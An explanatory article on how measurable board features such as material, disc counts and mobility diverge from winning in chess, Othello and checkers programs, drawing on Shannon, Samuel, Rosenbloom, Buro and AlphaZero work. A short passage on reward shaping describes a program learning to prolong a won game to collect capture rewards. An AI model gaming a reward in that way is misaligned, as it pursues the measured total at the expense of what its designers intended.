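# Proxy objectives in game-playing programs: how measurable board features diverge from intended goals

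## Goals, features and evaluation functions

A game-playing program chooses moves in a game such as chess, checkers, Othello or Go. Its designer usually wants it to win, but the program has to choose most of its moves long before it can check whether it has won. Designers therefore have the program choose moves that increase a number it can compute from the current board, such as how many more pieces it has than its opponent. This works to the extent that the number tends to rise and fall with the chance of winning. But the number can also rise while the chance of winning falls, and the program will then play badly even if it calculates the number correctly.

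The *intended goal* is what the designer wants to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *proxy objective* is a measurable quantity that a program maximises in place of the intended goal. The *victory rule* is the condition for winning a game, such as checkmate in chess or leaving the opponent without a move in checkers. It is exact and often a fair statement of the intended goal, but it applies only to the last position of a game.

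### Why the victory rule is not enough

Chess involves no chance once play begins, and both players can see the whole board, so every position belongs to one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. The mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, wrote this as a function f(P) of the position P, equal to +1 for a won position, 0 for a drawn one and −1 for a lost one. A machine that could compute f would need to look only one move ahead. It would never give up a winning position if it computed f for the position after each legal move and played a move with the highest value.

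In some games, a program can safely rely on a quantity computed from the position because it always determines which player can win. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. A program can evaluate a position by writing the pile sizes in binary, one under another, and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play; otherwise that player can force a win. For example, piles of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101 in binary. The columns contain two, one and two ones, so the player to move can win by taking two matches from the pile of 3. That leaves 001, 100 and 101, with an even count in every column.

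Nobody knows such a function for chess. In principle, a program could compute f from its definition by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. Shannon put the number of legal moves in a typical position at about 30, so a move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that examined a million variations a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A lookup table is also impractical, since it would need an entry for each of roughly 10⁴³ positions.

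Computers are still far too slow to search chess exhaustively. Hsu (2025), in *Computer Chess Programming as told by C.E. Shannon in the year 1950*, estimates that they have become about 10⁸ times faster since 1950, but an exhaustive search would have to cover about 10¹²⁰ variations. Researchers have recorded exact results for chess endings with up to seven pieces, in tables that take up roughly 150 terabytes, and they solved checkers in 2007. For most of a chess game, a program still has to estimate the value of a position.

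### Shannon's formula

A *feature* is a property of a position that a program can compute from the board. *Material*, the pieces each side has, is the most familiar one, and programs usually compare it as a weighted sum. *Mobility* is another: how many legal or useful moves a side has. An *evaluation function* is a formula or network that turns a position into a number estimating how good it is for one side. In the simplest kind, the program takes the difference between the two sides on each feature, multiplies it by a *weight*, the number that says how much the feature counts, and adds up the results. (Arthur Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, called such a measure an "intermediate goal" on the way to winning.)

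Written compactly, the illustration that Shannon gave for chess is:

```
f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP
       − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + ...
```

K, Q, R, B, N and P are the numbers of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. Δ is White's number minus Black's, so a positive total favours White. The total is measured in pawns. The values 9, 5, 3, 3 and 1 for queens to pawns come from the chess literature and summarise long experience.

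D, S and I count three sorts of weak pawn. Doubled pawns (D) are two pawns of one colour on the same file (column of squares). A backward pawn (S) has fallen behind a friendly pawn on the next file and cannot advance without being lost. An isolated pawn (I) has no friendly pawn on either neighbouring file. Each weakness subtracts half a pawn from its owner's score. M measures mobility as the number of legal moves, each worth a tenth of a pawn. The dots stand for terms Shannon left out of the illustration. His appendix lists candidates, including rooks on open files, pins, attacks on the squares around the king, and passed pawns, which have no enemy pawn in their way.

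Players never capture a king in chess, so ΔK is zero in every legal position. Shannon added the king term artificially to stand for checkmate, so the program in effect scores a mated side as one king short. Any weight larger than all the other terms combined would work, and 200 is enough, since even a side that had turned all eight pawns into queens would have material worth only 103. The formula therefore includes the victory rule, but in nearly every position a program evaluates, neither side is mated and the other terms determine the score.

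The weights determine how much of one feature makes up for a loss in another. A side that has given up a pawn but has twelve more legal moves than its opponent scores −1 + 1.2 = +0.2, so a program using the formula ranks that position above an even one. Shannon's *Scientific American* article *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950) points out that chess players already reason this way and might judge, for example, that Black has enough mobility to make up for a sacrificed pawn.

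Shannon called the function approximate for several reasons. Its principles are generalisations from many games, with only "a kind of statistical validity", and he thought that probably any of them could fail in some particular position. When he wrote that the side with more material has the better position "other things being equal", he added an exclamation mark in brackets. The weights of 0.5 and 0.1 were his own rough guesses. The formula also makes sense only in quiet positions. If White takes a queen and Black is about to take one back, White's nine-point lead is meaningless because it lasts only one turn.

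The two functions also differ in the values they take. The exact function has three possible values, while the approximate one has a more or less continuous range. Shannon thought this was appropriate because real players make mistakes, so a player who is a queen ahead has an easy win, while one who is a pawn ahead may have a very difficult one. For perfect players, the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one. The approximate function therefore partly estimates how hard a win will be to achieve, rather than whether one exists.

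Later programmers kept the form and added terms. *Chess* (Cafiero, 2026) reprints a hand-written middle-game function from Stockfish, a leading chess program. The function adds up eleven components, including bonuses for particular pieces on particular squares and scores for threats and space. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) describes programs as computing the score so that material dominates all the positional factors. Since 2020 Stockfish has used a neural network for evaluation, and the best programs generally do the same. Such a network has many more weights, set by training, but it still turns a position into an estimate.

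### Minimax search

An evaluation function scores a single position. To choose a move, a program also has to account for the opponent's reply, which it does by *minimax search*. It looks ahead, scores the last positions it reaches, and passes those scores back to the current position, assuming that each side picks the move best for itself. Programmers measure search depth in plies. A *ply* is one move by one player, so a full move in chess, with one turn for each side, is two plies.

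Suppose White has three possible moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The program applies its evaluation function to the nine positions that can result:

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +1, +2 | +1 |
| B | +9, −7, +3 | −7 |
| C | 0, +5, −6 | −6 |

Black wants a low score, so the program assumes that Black will answer A with the reply worth +1, B with the one worth −7 and C with the one worth −6. Shannon's tree has the same shape and the same three branch values. White then plays A, which has the largest of the three values, so the starting position gets the value +1. The highest number in the table is the +9 after B, but White can get it only if Black blunders.

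In symbols, write MᵢP for the position after White's move i, and MᵢⱼMᵢP for the position after Black's reply j to it. White chooses the i that attains

```
max over i of ( min over j of f(MᵢⱼMᵢP) )
```

and each further pair of plies adds another max and another min inside. The order matters, because Black chooses after seeing White's move.

If the last positions are all finished games, scored by the victory rule, minimax returns the exact value of the starting position. But a program has to stop sooner, because there are too many positions to search. Marsland gives an average of about 35 moves per chess position, which makes about 1.5 million last positions at four plies and 1.8 billion at six. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that provably cannot change the result, reduces the six-ply figure to about 86,000 at best, but the count still grows about 35-fold with every two extra plies.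 The evaluation function therefore has to score unfinished games, and its errors carry over into the choice of move.

### A queen for a checkmate

A smothered mate is a checkmate by a knight against a king whose own pieces block all its escape squares. A player often has to give away a queen to set one up.

In one position with White to move, White has a king on g1, a queen on c4, a knight on h6 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on h8, a queen on a3, a rook on a8 and pawns on g7 and h7. Excluding the kings, White's material is worth 9 + 3 + 3 = 15 and Black's is worth 9 + 5 + 2 = 16, so White is behind by the value of one pawn.

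White moves the queen to g8, beside the black king, giving check. The king cannot take the queen because White's knight guards that square. Black's only legal reply is to capture the queen with the rook, which then fills the king's last free square. White's knight moves to f7 and gives checkmate, since no black piece can capture it and a knight's check cannot be blocked.

In this position, a program that counts material and looks one move ahead for each side, two plies in all, rejects the queen move and misses a forced mate. After the queen move and the capture, White has 6 points against 16, a score of −10, which is 9 lower than before the move. Pulling the knight back to g4, out of reach of the pawn on g7, keeps the score at −1, and no other move does better within two plies. Adding the rest of Shannon's formula would not change the program's choice at this depth. The formula gives a tenth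 of a pawn per legal move, so White would need ninety extra moves to balance the queen.

A third ply lets the search reach the knight's final move, but this helps only if the program also tests for checkmate. A program that only counts pieces still scores the final position at −10, because the knight captured nothing. With the king term included, the score is about 200 − 10 = +190, so the program sacrifices its queen.

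Shannon expected this behaviour. His machine would sacrifice a queen readily, he wrote, provided the combination was complete "within its computing limits". The example he printed in *Scientific American* runs two plies longer: White gives up a rook, then the queen, and mates with a knight on the third move. A search that stops after four plies finds White 14 points worse off, and one that goes to five finds the mate. (Stopping at a fixed depth also causes the horizon effect, in which a loss lies just beyond the last ply.)

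Nine is still a reasonable value for a queen. Giving one away for nothing loses most games, and a program that ignored material would play far worse than one that counts it. The smothered mate is the kind of exception Shannon had in mind when he called such principles statistical. It is a clear example because the game ends in checkmate after three plies, which shows that the sacrifice was sound.

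### Three gaps

In the smothered mate position, the program maximised material, a board feature, but the designer wanted checkmate, which required a different move.

Reward and winning can also diverge during training. Many programs learn by playing games and receiving a *reward*, a number whose total they learn to increase. If the only reward is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, a larger average reward means more wins. But a single number at the end of a long game gives the program little information, so designers often add rewards for intermediate progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. A program that receives a point for each piece it captures and a point for winning may learn to prolong a won game to capture more pieces. The capture count is then part of what the program learns to pursue, whereas in the smothered mate it stood in for a result that the search could not reach.

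Winning may also differ from what the designer wanted. Shannon said that the chess problem was "of no importance in itself". He hoped work on it would yield techniques for practical jobs such as routing telephone calls, and a program could win at chess without yielding any. Samuel kept standard openings out of his checkers program, though they would have improved its play, because he was studying how machines learn. Even a designer who only wants an opponent may not want the strongest one. Shannon joked that a designer who lost to his own machine could, if "sufficiently nettled", weaken it by cutting the depth of its search.

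Unlimited computing power would close the gap between features and winning, because a program that could search every line to its end would not need estimates. But if the reward were badly chosen, more power would only make the program maximize the wrong total more reliably. Perfect play may also fail to give designers what they want beyond winning. Shannon described a chess game between two players of unlimited intellect. They sit down, draw colours and look over the pieces, and then either one resigns or they agree to a draw. Neither has made a mistake under the victory rule, but a designer who wanted an opponent to play against would find them of little use.

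## Why counting pieces misleads: Othello and chess

In Othello, the player with more discs at the end wins. A program that tries to maximise its disc count after every move is therefore pursuing the quantity that decides the game, but too early. It plays badly because discs change colour throughout the game and a player who owns most of them tends to run out of good moves.

### The rules of Othello

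Othello players use discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The board has eight columns, a to h from the left, and eight rows, 1 to 8 from the top. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares, and Black moves first. A player moves by placing a disc on an empty square so that one or more enemy discs lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between it and another of the player's own discs. The player then flips those enemy discs to their own colour. Discs never leave the board. A player must pass if no move would flip a disc, but otherwise has to move, even if every available move is bad. The game ends when neither player can move, usually after 60 moves with the board full.

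A disc in a corner keeps its colour for the rest of the game, because an opponent can only flip a disc by getting on both sides of it. Discs of the same colour that extend from the corner along the edge are safe too. Players call a disc *stable* if it can never be flipped. A player who moves early to an X-square, the square diagonally next to a corner, usually loses that corner.

*Othello Is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports a computer proof that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. It defines the score as the difference in discs at the end of the game, so the exact value of a position is the score that perfect play from there would lead to. The current difference in discs seems like a natural estimate of that value, since both are measured in discs.

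### Taking as many discs as possible

Rosenbloom (1981), in *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program*, examined this idea and two alternatives in the analysis of Othello on which he based his program Iago. Iago won all eight of its games against other programs at a tournament in Santa Cruz in January 1981.

The first approach, which he called the maximum disc strategy, is to play the move that captures the most discs. His evidence against it is Iago's game at Santa Cruz against a program called The Moor. After 30 moves The Moor, playing White, led 32 discs to 2, but it lost the game 51 to 13.

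Rosenbloom attributed the collapse to White's loss of mobility and to the fact that nothing prevented Black from recapturing White's discs. A player has to flip enemy discs to move, and greedy play over the first 30 moves had left The Moor only two to flip. Iago limited The Moor to a few legal moves at a time and, when it could, made sure they were all bad.

The game is an imperfect test of the maximum disc strategy. Rosenbloom thought The Moor was greedy enough to show the strategy's weakness but probably not a pure disc maximiser. He had also played about ten games against a program that did follow the strategy. He described that program as very poor but reported no scores from those games.

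The same thing happens to human beginners. In the strategy book *Othello*, 2001 world champion Rose (2005) describes a position in which White has nine legal moves and chooses the one that flips the most discs, nine. This raises the number of moves open to Black from seven to seventeen. After Black's reply, White has two legal moves left, and both give up a corner. Rose blames which discs White flipped more than how many. Seven of the nine were *frontier discs*, which border empty squares, and flipping them turned them from targets for White into targets for Black.

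Rose also used a playing program, WZebra, to test what happens when one side gets extra turns. He started from a common expert opening in which WZebra, looking 20 moves ahead, estimated that White would win by 1.73 discs. He then gave White an extra turn, and the estimate fell to −8.84. As White kept moving and Black did nothing, it fell to −10.05 and eventually to −34.63, when White had no moves left and Black had a single disc. White's disc count rose with every turn while its expected result got worse. These are one program's estimates from one opening, but they are useful because Rose changed only the number of turns White took.

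### Giving each square a weight

A designer might instead value discs by their position. The weighted square strategy gives each disc the value of the square it occupies, which is high for a corner and low for an X-square. The program maximises the difference between the two sides' totals.

An early version of Iago played this way at a tournament at Northwestern University in June 1980. It won three games, lost one and drew one against the other programs, so the weights were an improvement on counting every disc equally. But it lost to both human entrants. Hiroshi Inoue, then the world champion, beat it 43 to 21. Late in that game Inoue made six moves in a row, two of them to corners, because Iago had no legal move.

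The position just before those six moves shows a limit of any weighted sum of discs. It was White's turn, and playing c8 and then h8 made seven squares of the bottom edge permanently white. If it had been Black's turn, Black could have played c8 first and made seven squares of the same edge permanently black. The discs are the same in both cases, so the weighted sum is the same too, whatever values the squares are given.

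Fixed square values also mislead when taking a corner helps the opponent more than the player who takes it. In the first game of the 1980 world championship match, Jonathan Cerf moved to the X-square g2 against Takuya Mimura. Mimura later took the corner at h1, which made his discs on the right edge stable, but this let Cerf secure the other three sides, and he won 44 to 20. Iago also gave up three corners in its win over The Moor.

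Rose describes a subtler case from the 1992 All Japan Championship. Hideshi Tamenori, whom many consider the greatest player of all time, let his opponent Ken'ichi Ishii take a corner and then filled the empty square next to it. The exchange gave Ishii no new safe moves and removed one he had before, and it was his turn again. Tamenori gave up the corner and the stable edges that came with it to make Ishii move first in a position where having to move was a disadvantage.

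### Taking as few discs as possible

If owning many discs is a handicap, a program could try to own as few as possible. Rosenbloom called this the minimum disc strategy. It works to some extent, because a player with few discs usually has plenty of enemy discs to flip and therefore many moves. Rosenbloom regarded it as an approximation to mobility with the wrong emphasis.

His counterexample is a position in which Black, to move, has 7 discs to White's 39. Black has only two legal moves, and each lets White take a corner, yet a program that minimises its discs would rate the position as excellent for Black. Having few discs usually gives a player more moves, but here Black's discs are in the wrong places.

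This is thin evidence about how well the strategy works. Rosenbloom said he had no direct experience with it, and he took the position from another author. But it is enough to show that maximising and minimising the disc difference use the same number, and that neither can distinguish a side with seven well-placed discs from a side with seven badly placed ones.

In his book, Rose makes the same point with two positions that differ only in whether the disc on f5 is black or white. Black is to move in both. If the disc is black, Black can use it to move to f3, which keeps Black's discs compact and forces White to play towards the outside. Rose judges that this gives Black a considerable advantage. If the disc is white, he judges the position even. A player following the minimum disc strategy as Black would prefer the second position because it has one black disc fewer, even though it is worse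 for Black.

### Chess endings with extra material

Counting works much better in chess than in Othello, because a captured piece does not come back. The only way to gain a new piece is to move a pawn to the far end of the board. But some endings are drawn even though one side is far ahead on the count. In the table below, each side has a king and the pieces listed, and the count uses the piece values from Shannon's formula.

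| White's extra pieces | Black's extra pieces | Count | Result with best play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop and knight | None | +6 | White wins |
| Two knights | None | +6 | Draw |
| Two knights | One pawn | +5 | White wins in some positions |
| Rook | None | +5 | White wins |
| Bishop and rook's pawn (wrong bishop, black king in the corner) | None | +4 | Draw |
| Pawn on e5, with the white king on e6 and the black king on e8 | None | +1 | White wins |

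(The results leave aside positions in which White loses a piece at once.)

Two knights can checkmate a bare king only if the defender makes a mistake. White can drive the king to the edge of the board and take away its remaining squares, but the king then usually has no legal move before the second knight is ready to give check, and the game is a draw by stalemate.

Giving Black a pawn can turn this draw into a loss for Black. White uses one knight to block the pawn while the king and the other knight trap the black king. At the right moment, the knight blocking the pawn leaves to help give mate. Black can then move the pawn, so there is no stalemate. This works only if the pawn has not advanced too far. The extra pawn lowers White's count from +6 to +5 but improves White's result.

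The bishop and rook's pawn fail to win for a different reason. A rook's pawn is one on the a-file or the h-file, so it promotes in a corner. Suppose White has a pawn on the h-file and a bishop that moves on light squares. The pawn has to promote on h8, a dark square that the bishop can never attack. If the black king reaches h8, White cannot drive it out. With the white king on g6 and the pawn on h6, for example, advancing the pawn to h7 leaves Black in stalemate. A bishop on dark squares could check the king out of the corner and win. In the piece count, a bishop is worth 3 whichever colour of square it moves on.

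Adjusting the weights would not help much. A program that compared the last two rows of the table by material would choose the draw at +4 over the win at +1. To reverse that choice, its designer would have to value a lone pawn above a pawn and a bishop, which would ruin its play in other positions. Shannon's mobility term does not help either. White's king and two knights have more legal moves than Black's king, so the term adds to White's lead in a drawn position.

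These endings are not a fair test of Shannon's whole formula, which he wrote mainly for the middle game. He said he would not consider the endgame at all and recommended separate programs for the different phases. A modern program can also look up endings this small in a table of exact results. The difficulty arises earlier, when a program must decide whether to exchange pieces and the resulting ending is still beyond its search.

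### Giving up material for a better position

Material can also mislead in the middle game. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) distinguish sacrifices made for concrete tactical reasons, such as a mating attack, from those made for a long-term improvement in position. The sacrifice that leads to the smothered mate in the previous section is tactical, and a search that goes one ply deeper finds the mate. With a positional sacrifice, there may be no single move at which a deeper search would find the benefit.

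A famous example comes from the 1953 Candidates Tournament in Zurich, where Tigran Petrosian had Black against Samuel Reshevsky. Material was even, but Reshevsky had two strong pawns in the centre and Petrosian's pieces were tied down in front of them. On move 25 Petrosian put a rook on e6, where a white bishop could take it. Reshevsky took it two moves later and Petrosian recaptured with a pawn. Petrosian had given up a rook for a bishop and was two points behind.

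In return Petrosian got a good square for a knight, which went to d5, in front of White's pawns, and stayed there. No white pawn could attack that square, and neither could White's remaining bishop, which moved only on dark squares. Reshevsky soon gave a rook back for a bishop and a pawn, and the players agreed to a draw on move 41. The draw shows that Petrosian could hold a position that a material count scores as clearly worse for him, though it does not prove that the sacrifice was the only good move. Under Shannon's formula he would have needed twenty extra legal moves to make up the two points, and a knight on d5 adds far fewer.

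A lower-valued piece is sometimes more useful because of where it stands. In *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, Hsu (2022) gives a position with a white king on g7, a white rook on h6 and a black king on e8, in which White threatens mate on h8. If Black has a knight on d6, it can jump to f5, where it checks the king and attacks the rook. If Black has a rook on d6 instead, Black's count is two points higher, but Black loses that defence. Black might still be able to castle in either case. Even a shallow search would find the knight move, so this error is easier to correct than the one involving Petrosian's sacrifice.

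### Piece values under different rules

The usual piece values describe how pieces perform under the current rules of chess. Tomašev and colleagues could estimate how the values change with the rules because DeepMind's AlphaZero program learns a game by playing against itself, without human examples. They trained it separately on standard chess and nine variants, then generated 10,000 fast games for each.

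To estimate the values, they fitted a simplified evaluation function to positions from those games:

```
g(s) = tanh(w₀ + w₁ΔP + w₂ΔN + w₃ΔB + w₄ΔR + w₅ΔQ)
```

Here Δ is the difference in the number of pieces of each kind between the player to move and the opponent, and tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1. They chose the weights that minimized the average squared error between g(s) and the result of the game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. They then divided the weights by the pawn's weight, so that a pawn is worth 1 in every variant.

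| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| No castling in the first 10 moves | 3.14 | 3.40 | 5.37 | 9.85 |
| Pawns move only one square | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Stalemate is a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Players may capture their own pieces | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
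| Pawns may move backwards | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Semi-torpedo: pawns may move two squares from their second or third rank | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.30 |
| Torpedo: pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The biggest changes in piece values come from rules that make pawns more mobile. When pawns can move sideways, the queen's value drops from 9.5 pawns to 5.92. The queen moves exactly as before, but its value is measured in pawns, and each pawn is now worth more. A player who gives up a knight for two pawns loses about 1.05 points in standard chess but gains about 0.2 in the sideways variant. Tomašev and colleagues saw AlphaZero often make such exchanges in that variant. A program that kept the standard values would usually avoid them.

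In the variant where stalemate wins, two knights can force a bare king into stalemate, so the drawn ending in the earlier table becomes a win. But the estimated value of two knights falls slightly, from 6.10 to 5.90. The estimates are averages over whole games, and an ending this rare has little effect on them. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who assessed the variants for the paper, also found that the new rule changed certain endings but had little effect on openings and middle games.

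Tomašev and colleagues warn against treating their estimates as a gold standard. The sample does not cover the full variety of human play, and AlphaZero's games last longer than human ones. They are somewhat reassured that their method gives values near the traditional ones for standard chess, although their 5.63 for a rook is just above the range of 4.5 to 5.5 that they quote from existing systems. Small differences between variants may therefore mean little, but a fall of more than a third in the value of every piece is hard to attribute to the method.

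### When a count is informative

A lead is more informative if it is likely to last, which is why Shannon restricted his formula to quiet positions. In the middle of an Othello game, the opponent can often flip newly won discs straight back. Stable discs can never be flipped, so a lead in them is more informative than a lead in ordinary discs. Iago's final evaluation function has one term for stability on the edges, one for stable discs in the interior and two for mobility, but none for the number of discs.

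But permanent advantages tend to appear late. Rosenbloom found the term for interior stable discs only marginally useful, because close games seldom had many of them before Iago could search to the end. His method for finding them was also incomplete, and in one position it recognised 4 out of 12. A program that counted only permanent advantages would have little to evaluate in the first half of the game, so Iago also needed a measure of mobility.

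The usefulness of a feature also depends on the stage of the game. About 13 moves before the end, Iago could usually search every line to its finish, and it then chose moves by the final difference in discs. Relying on disc difference had ruined The Moor at move 30, when its opponent still had time to flip the discs back, but a final count could not be reversed. In chess, a weakness can even become a strength. Shannon listed an exposed king as a weakness "until the end game", and in the ending with a single pawn on e5, White wins because the king has walked up to e6 in front of it. A formula that penalised exposed kings throughout the game would discourage this winning plan.

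The usefulness of a count also depends on how other features tend to change when it rises. When a chess player wins a rook, the opponent loses all of that rook's moves, so material and mobility usually improve together. In Othello, taking discs tends to reduce a player's mobility, because each disc taken leaves one fewer to flip. The condition "other things being equal" is therefore a reasonable approximation for material in chess but a poor one for discs in Othello. It also fails in chess in the case of Petrosian's sacrifice, because the rook he gave up was much less useful than the knight that replaced it in the defence.

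Counting legal moves can also mislead. Rosenbloom did not use the plain difference in legal moves because he thought that having 4 moves against 1 was a bigger advantage than having 15 against 11. He divided the difference by the total number of moves plus two and multiplied by 1,000, which gives about 429 in the first case and 143 in the second. This formula still counts every legal move as an asset, even a bad one. In its game against the program that finished second at Santa Cruz, Iago reached a position with eleven legal moves, seven of which gave up a corner immediately.

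## How the weights are set, and what learning leaves fixed

Shannon took some of his weights from chess books and guessed the others. In 1959 Samuel reported that his checkers program had set most of its own weights, and that such a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it in 8 to 10 hours of playing time. Later programs learned from millions of positions. But a designer still has to decide what a program learns from, and a program that learns from games can be badly wrong about positions that rarely occur in those games.

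### Samuel's list of terms

Samuel's program scored a position by adding up weighted features, as Shannon's formula does. The most important feature was piece advantage, in which three ordinary pieces counted as much as two kings. Samuel also supplied a list of 38 other terms, of which the program used 16 at a time and kept 22 in reserve. He did not specify how much each of these was worth, or even whether a high value was good or bad.

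Many of the terms were counts that a checkers player would recognise, such as how many squares a side could move to or how many kings it had in the centre. Others were less obvious, such as one that measured how a side's pieces were spread around a diagonal of the board, which Samuel had found more or less by accident. Some terms combined two features. One of these might equal 1 when a side was ahead in mobility but behind in control of the centre, and 0 otherwise.

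### Learning from a later score

The program adjusted its weights by comparing two scores. On each turn it scored the current position with its formula and saved the result. On its next turn it searched ahead from the new position and used minimax to pass a score back. Samuel called the later score minus the earlier one *delta*. With perfect evaluation and perfect play on both sides, the score would not change between turns, so delta would be zero.

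Suppose mobility contributes +8 to a position's score and kings in the centre contribute −4, for a total of +4. One turn later, the search finds a way to win a piece and returns +20. Delta is +16, so the first score was probably too low. Mobility, which raised that score, should have had more weight, and kings in the centre, which lowered it, should have had less.

The program made this change indirectly. For each term it kept a correlation C, a running average of how often the sign of the term's contribution agreed with the sign of delta:

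```
new C = old C + (±1 − old C) / N
```

The ±1 is +1 when the signs agree and −1 when they disagree. If C is 0.20 and N is 16, one agreement raises C to 0.25 and one disagreement lowers it to 0.125. N rose in steps from 16 to a maximum of 256, so each move changed C less as evidence accumulated.

The program gave the largest weight to the term with the largest correlation. The other weights dropped steeply because Samuel made all of them powers of 2. After 42 games in one series of tests, the leading term had a correlation of 0.45 and a weight of 2¹⁸, while the twelfth had a correlation of 0.10 and a weight of 2⁴. A correlation 4.5 times as large produced a weight more than 16,000 times as large. If a correlation became negative, the program reversed the sign of the term.

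### Replacing terms and playing Alpha against Beta

The program also changed which terms it used. After every move, it put a mark against the active term with the lowest correlation. When a term had eight marks, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the term at the top. The program replaced a term about every eight moves, and a rejected term was tried again after about 176 moves.

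Samuel tested whether the changes helped by having the program play as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula after each move, while Beta kept the same formula for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after three of these the program set the weight of Alpha's leading term to zero. Samuel included this step because small improvements can lead to a formula that no further small change improves, even though a very different one would be better.

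In the first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Its play was extremely poor during the first seven games, but by the end observers described it as better than average. The learning was erratic, and at least 20 different terms had the largest weight at some point.

One cause was bad play by the opponent. If Beta blundered, Alpha's score jumped, and Alpha changed its weights as though its earlier evaluation had been wrong. Samuel made the program correct fewer terms when delta was positive, and had it replace terms every 32 moves instead of every eight. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, and its weights were much steadier. He warned that the two sets of results were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's formula for part of the second series.

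### Measuring a formula with itself

Samuel saw a logical difficulty in this procedure. Alpha needed a trustworthy measure of its performance to improve its formula, but the only measure available was the formula itself.

He answered that the formula matters less the further ahead a program looks. A crude score may be useless for comparing two similar moves, but over many moves it can still show which player's position is improving. In the example above, the first score depended on rough guesses about mobility and kings, while the second reflected the capture of a piece, so Alpha could use the second to correct the first.

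This answer works only if the later score carries some information about winning. Samuel pointed out in a footnote that a program that adjusts its formula to make earlier and later scores agree might keep only terms that never change, such as the number of squares on the checkerboard. Every position would then get the same score and delta would always be zero, so the formula would look perfect but be useless for choosing moves.

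Samuel prevented this by requiring the program to include piece advantage in every score and by keeping the term's sign and weight fixed during learning. Piece advantage also had extra influence on the other terms, because the program doubled its corrections when a change in the piece count had contributed to delta.

The sign mattered most. If Samuel had reversed it, the program would have tried to lose its pieces, as players do in give-away checkers. Learning would not have corrected the mistake, since the program would have kept whatever terms helped it lose pieces and could only have learned, in his words, "a better and better give-away game". He therefore regarded the sign as one of the instructions defining the program's task. An experimenter who did not know the right sign could find it by testing, but would still have to set it before the program began to learn.

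The program tested separately for the winning condition, that the opponent has no moves left, but this occurs only at the end of a game, usually further ahead than the search could reach. The matches between Alpha and Beta provided another check, because the winner of a finished game does not depend on either player's formula. This check was coarse, since it gave only one result per game, and Samuel stopped games still unfinished after 70 moves and judged them by their final positions.

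### The later checkers programs

A weighted sum gives a feature the same value whatever else is on the board, but in checkers the value of one feature often depends on others. Samuel's next version, described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), replaced the sum with what he called signature tables. Each table covered a small group of features and had a separate entry for every combination of their values. The program filled in the entries from records of games between strong players, on the assumption that the moves in those games were the best ones.

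Samuel thought this method was much better than the earlier one, though the program still could not beat the best players. In a 1965 match against the world champion, W. F. Hellman, it lost all four games played by mail and drew one played hurriedly in person. People still supplied the features, and he had found no effective way for the program to generate new ones.

By 1980 Samuel was more pessimistic. In an unpublished draft epilogue to the two papers, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he wrote that his hopes for the signature tables "were never realized". He said that after a promising start, even players below master level had discovered basic limitations in the program and could lead it into kinds of play where it did very badly. He did not describe these positions or report any scores, so we can't easily tell how serious the weakness was. But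 his account suggests that a program can do well in ordinary games and still lose to weaker players who know where its evaluation fails.

Samuel also came to doubt his learning method. After each comparison, the program credited or blamed all its features more or less indiscriminately, and the weights improved only on average over many games. He called its success "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of merit in the procedure. He now thought the program should also have learned from experts' explanations of their moves.

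### Logistello's fitted weights

Faster computers made it practical to fit far more weights. *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* (Buro, 2000) describes Buro's Othello program Logistello, which beat the world champion Takeshi Murakami 6–0 in August 1997. Its evaluation function had about 1.2 million weights, and Buro set none of them by hand.

Logistello used patterns of squares as features. One pattern was the eight squares of the left edge. Each square can be empty, black or white, so the edge has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible arrangements, and the program could learn a separate value for each. A three-by-three corner block has 19,683 arrangements. This block includes both the corner and the X-square, so a disc on the X-square could count against its owner while the corner was empty and do no harm once the owner held the corner. The early version of Iago, with its fixed square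 weights, gave the disc the same value in both cases. Logistello also had separate weights for 13 stages of the game.

To evaluate a position, the program looked up the value of each pattern on the board and added the values together. Buro chose the weights w that made the total squared error over the training positions as small as possible:

```
E(w) = Σ (rᵢ − e(pᵢ))²
```

Here e(pᵢ) is the formula's score for position pᵢ, and rᵢ is the score it should have given. Buro used several million positions from games the program played against itself. Each rᵢ was the position's minimax value or an approximation of it, not just the result of the game in which the position occurred. Many of these values could come from exhaustive searches near the end of a game, which are more reliable than the evaluation function.

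Fitting all the weights together made the program much stronger. Buro's previous method used the same patterns and training positions but estimated each arrangement's value separately. In matches of 140 games at equal search depth, the old version scored between 26% and 35% against the new one. At the greater depths he tested, it needed about two extra plies to match the new one. Buro had also removed the old version's mobility features, because the patterns could approximate mobility.

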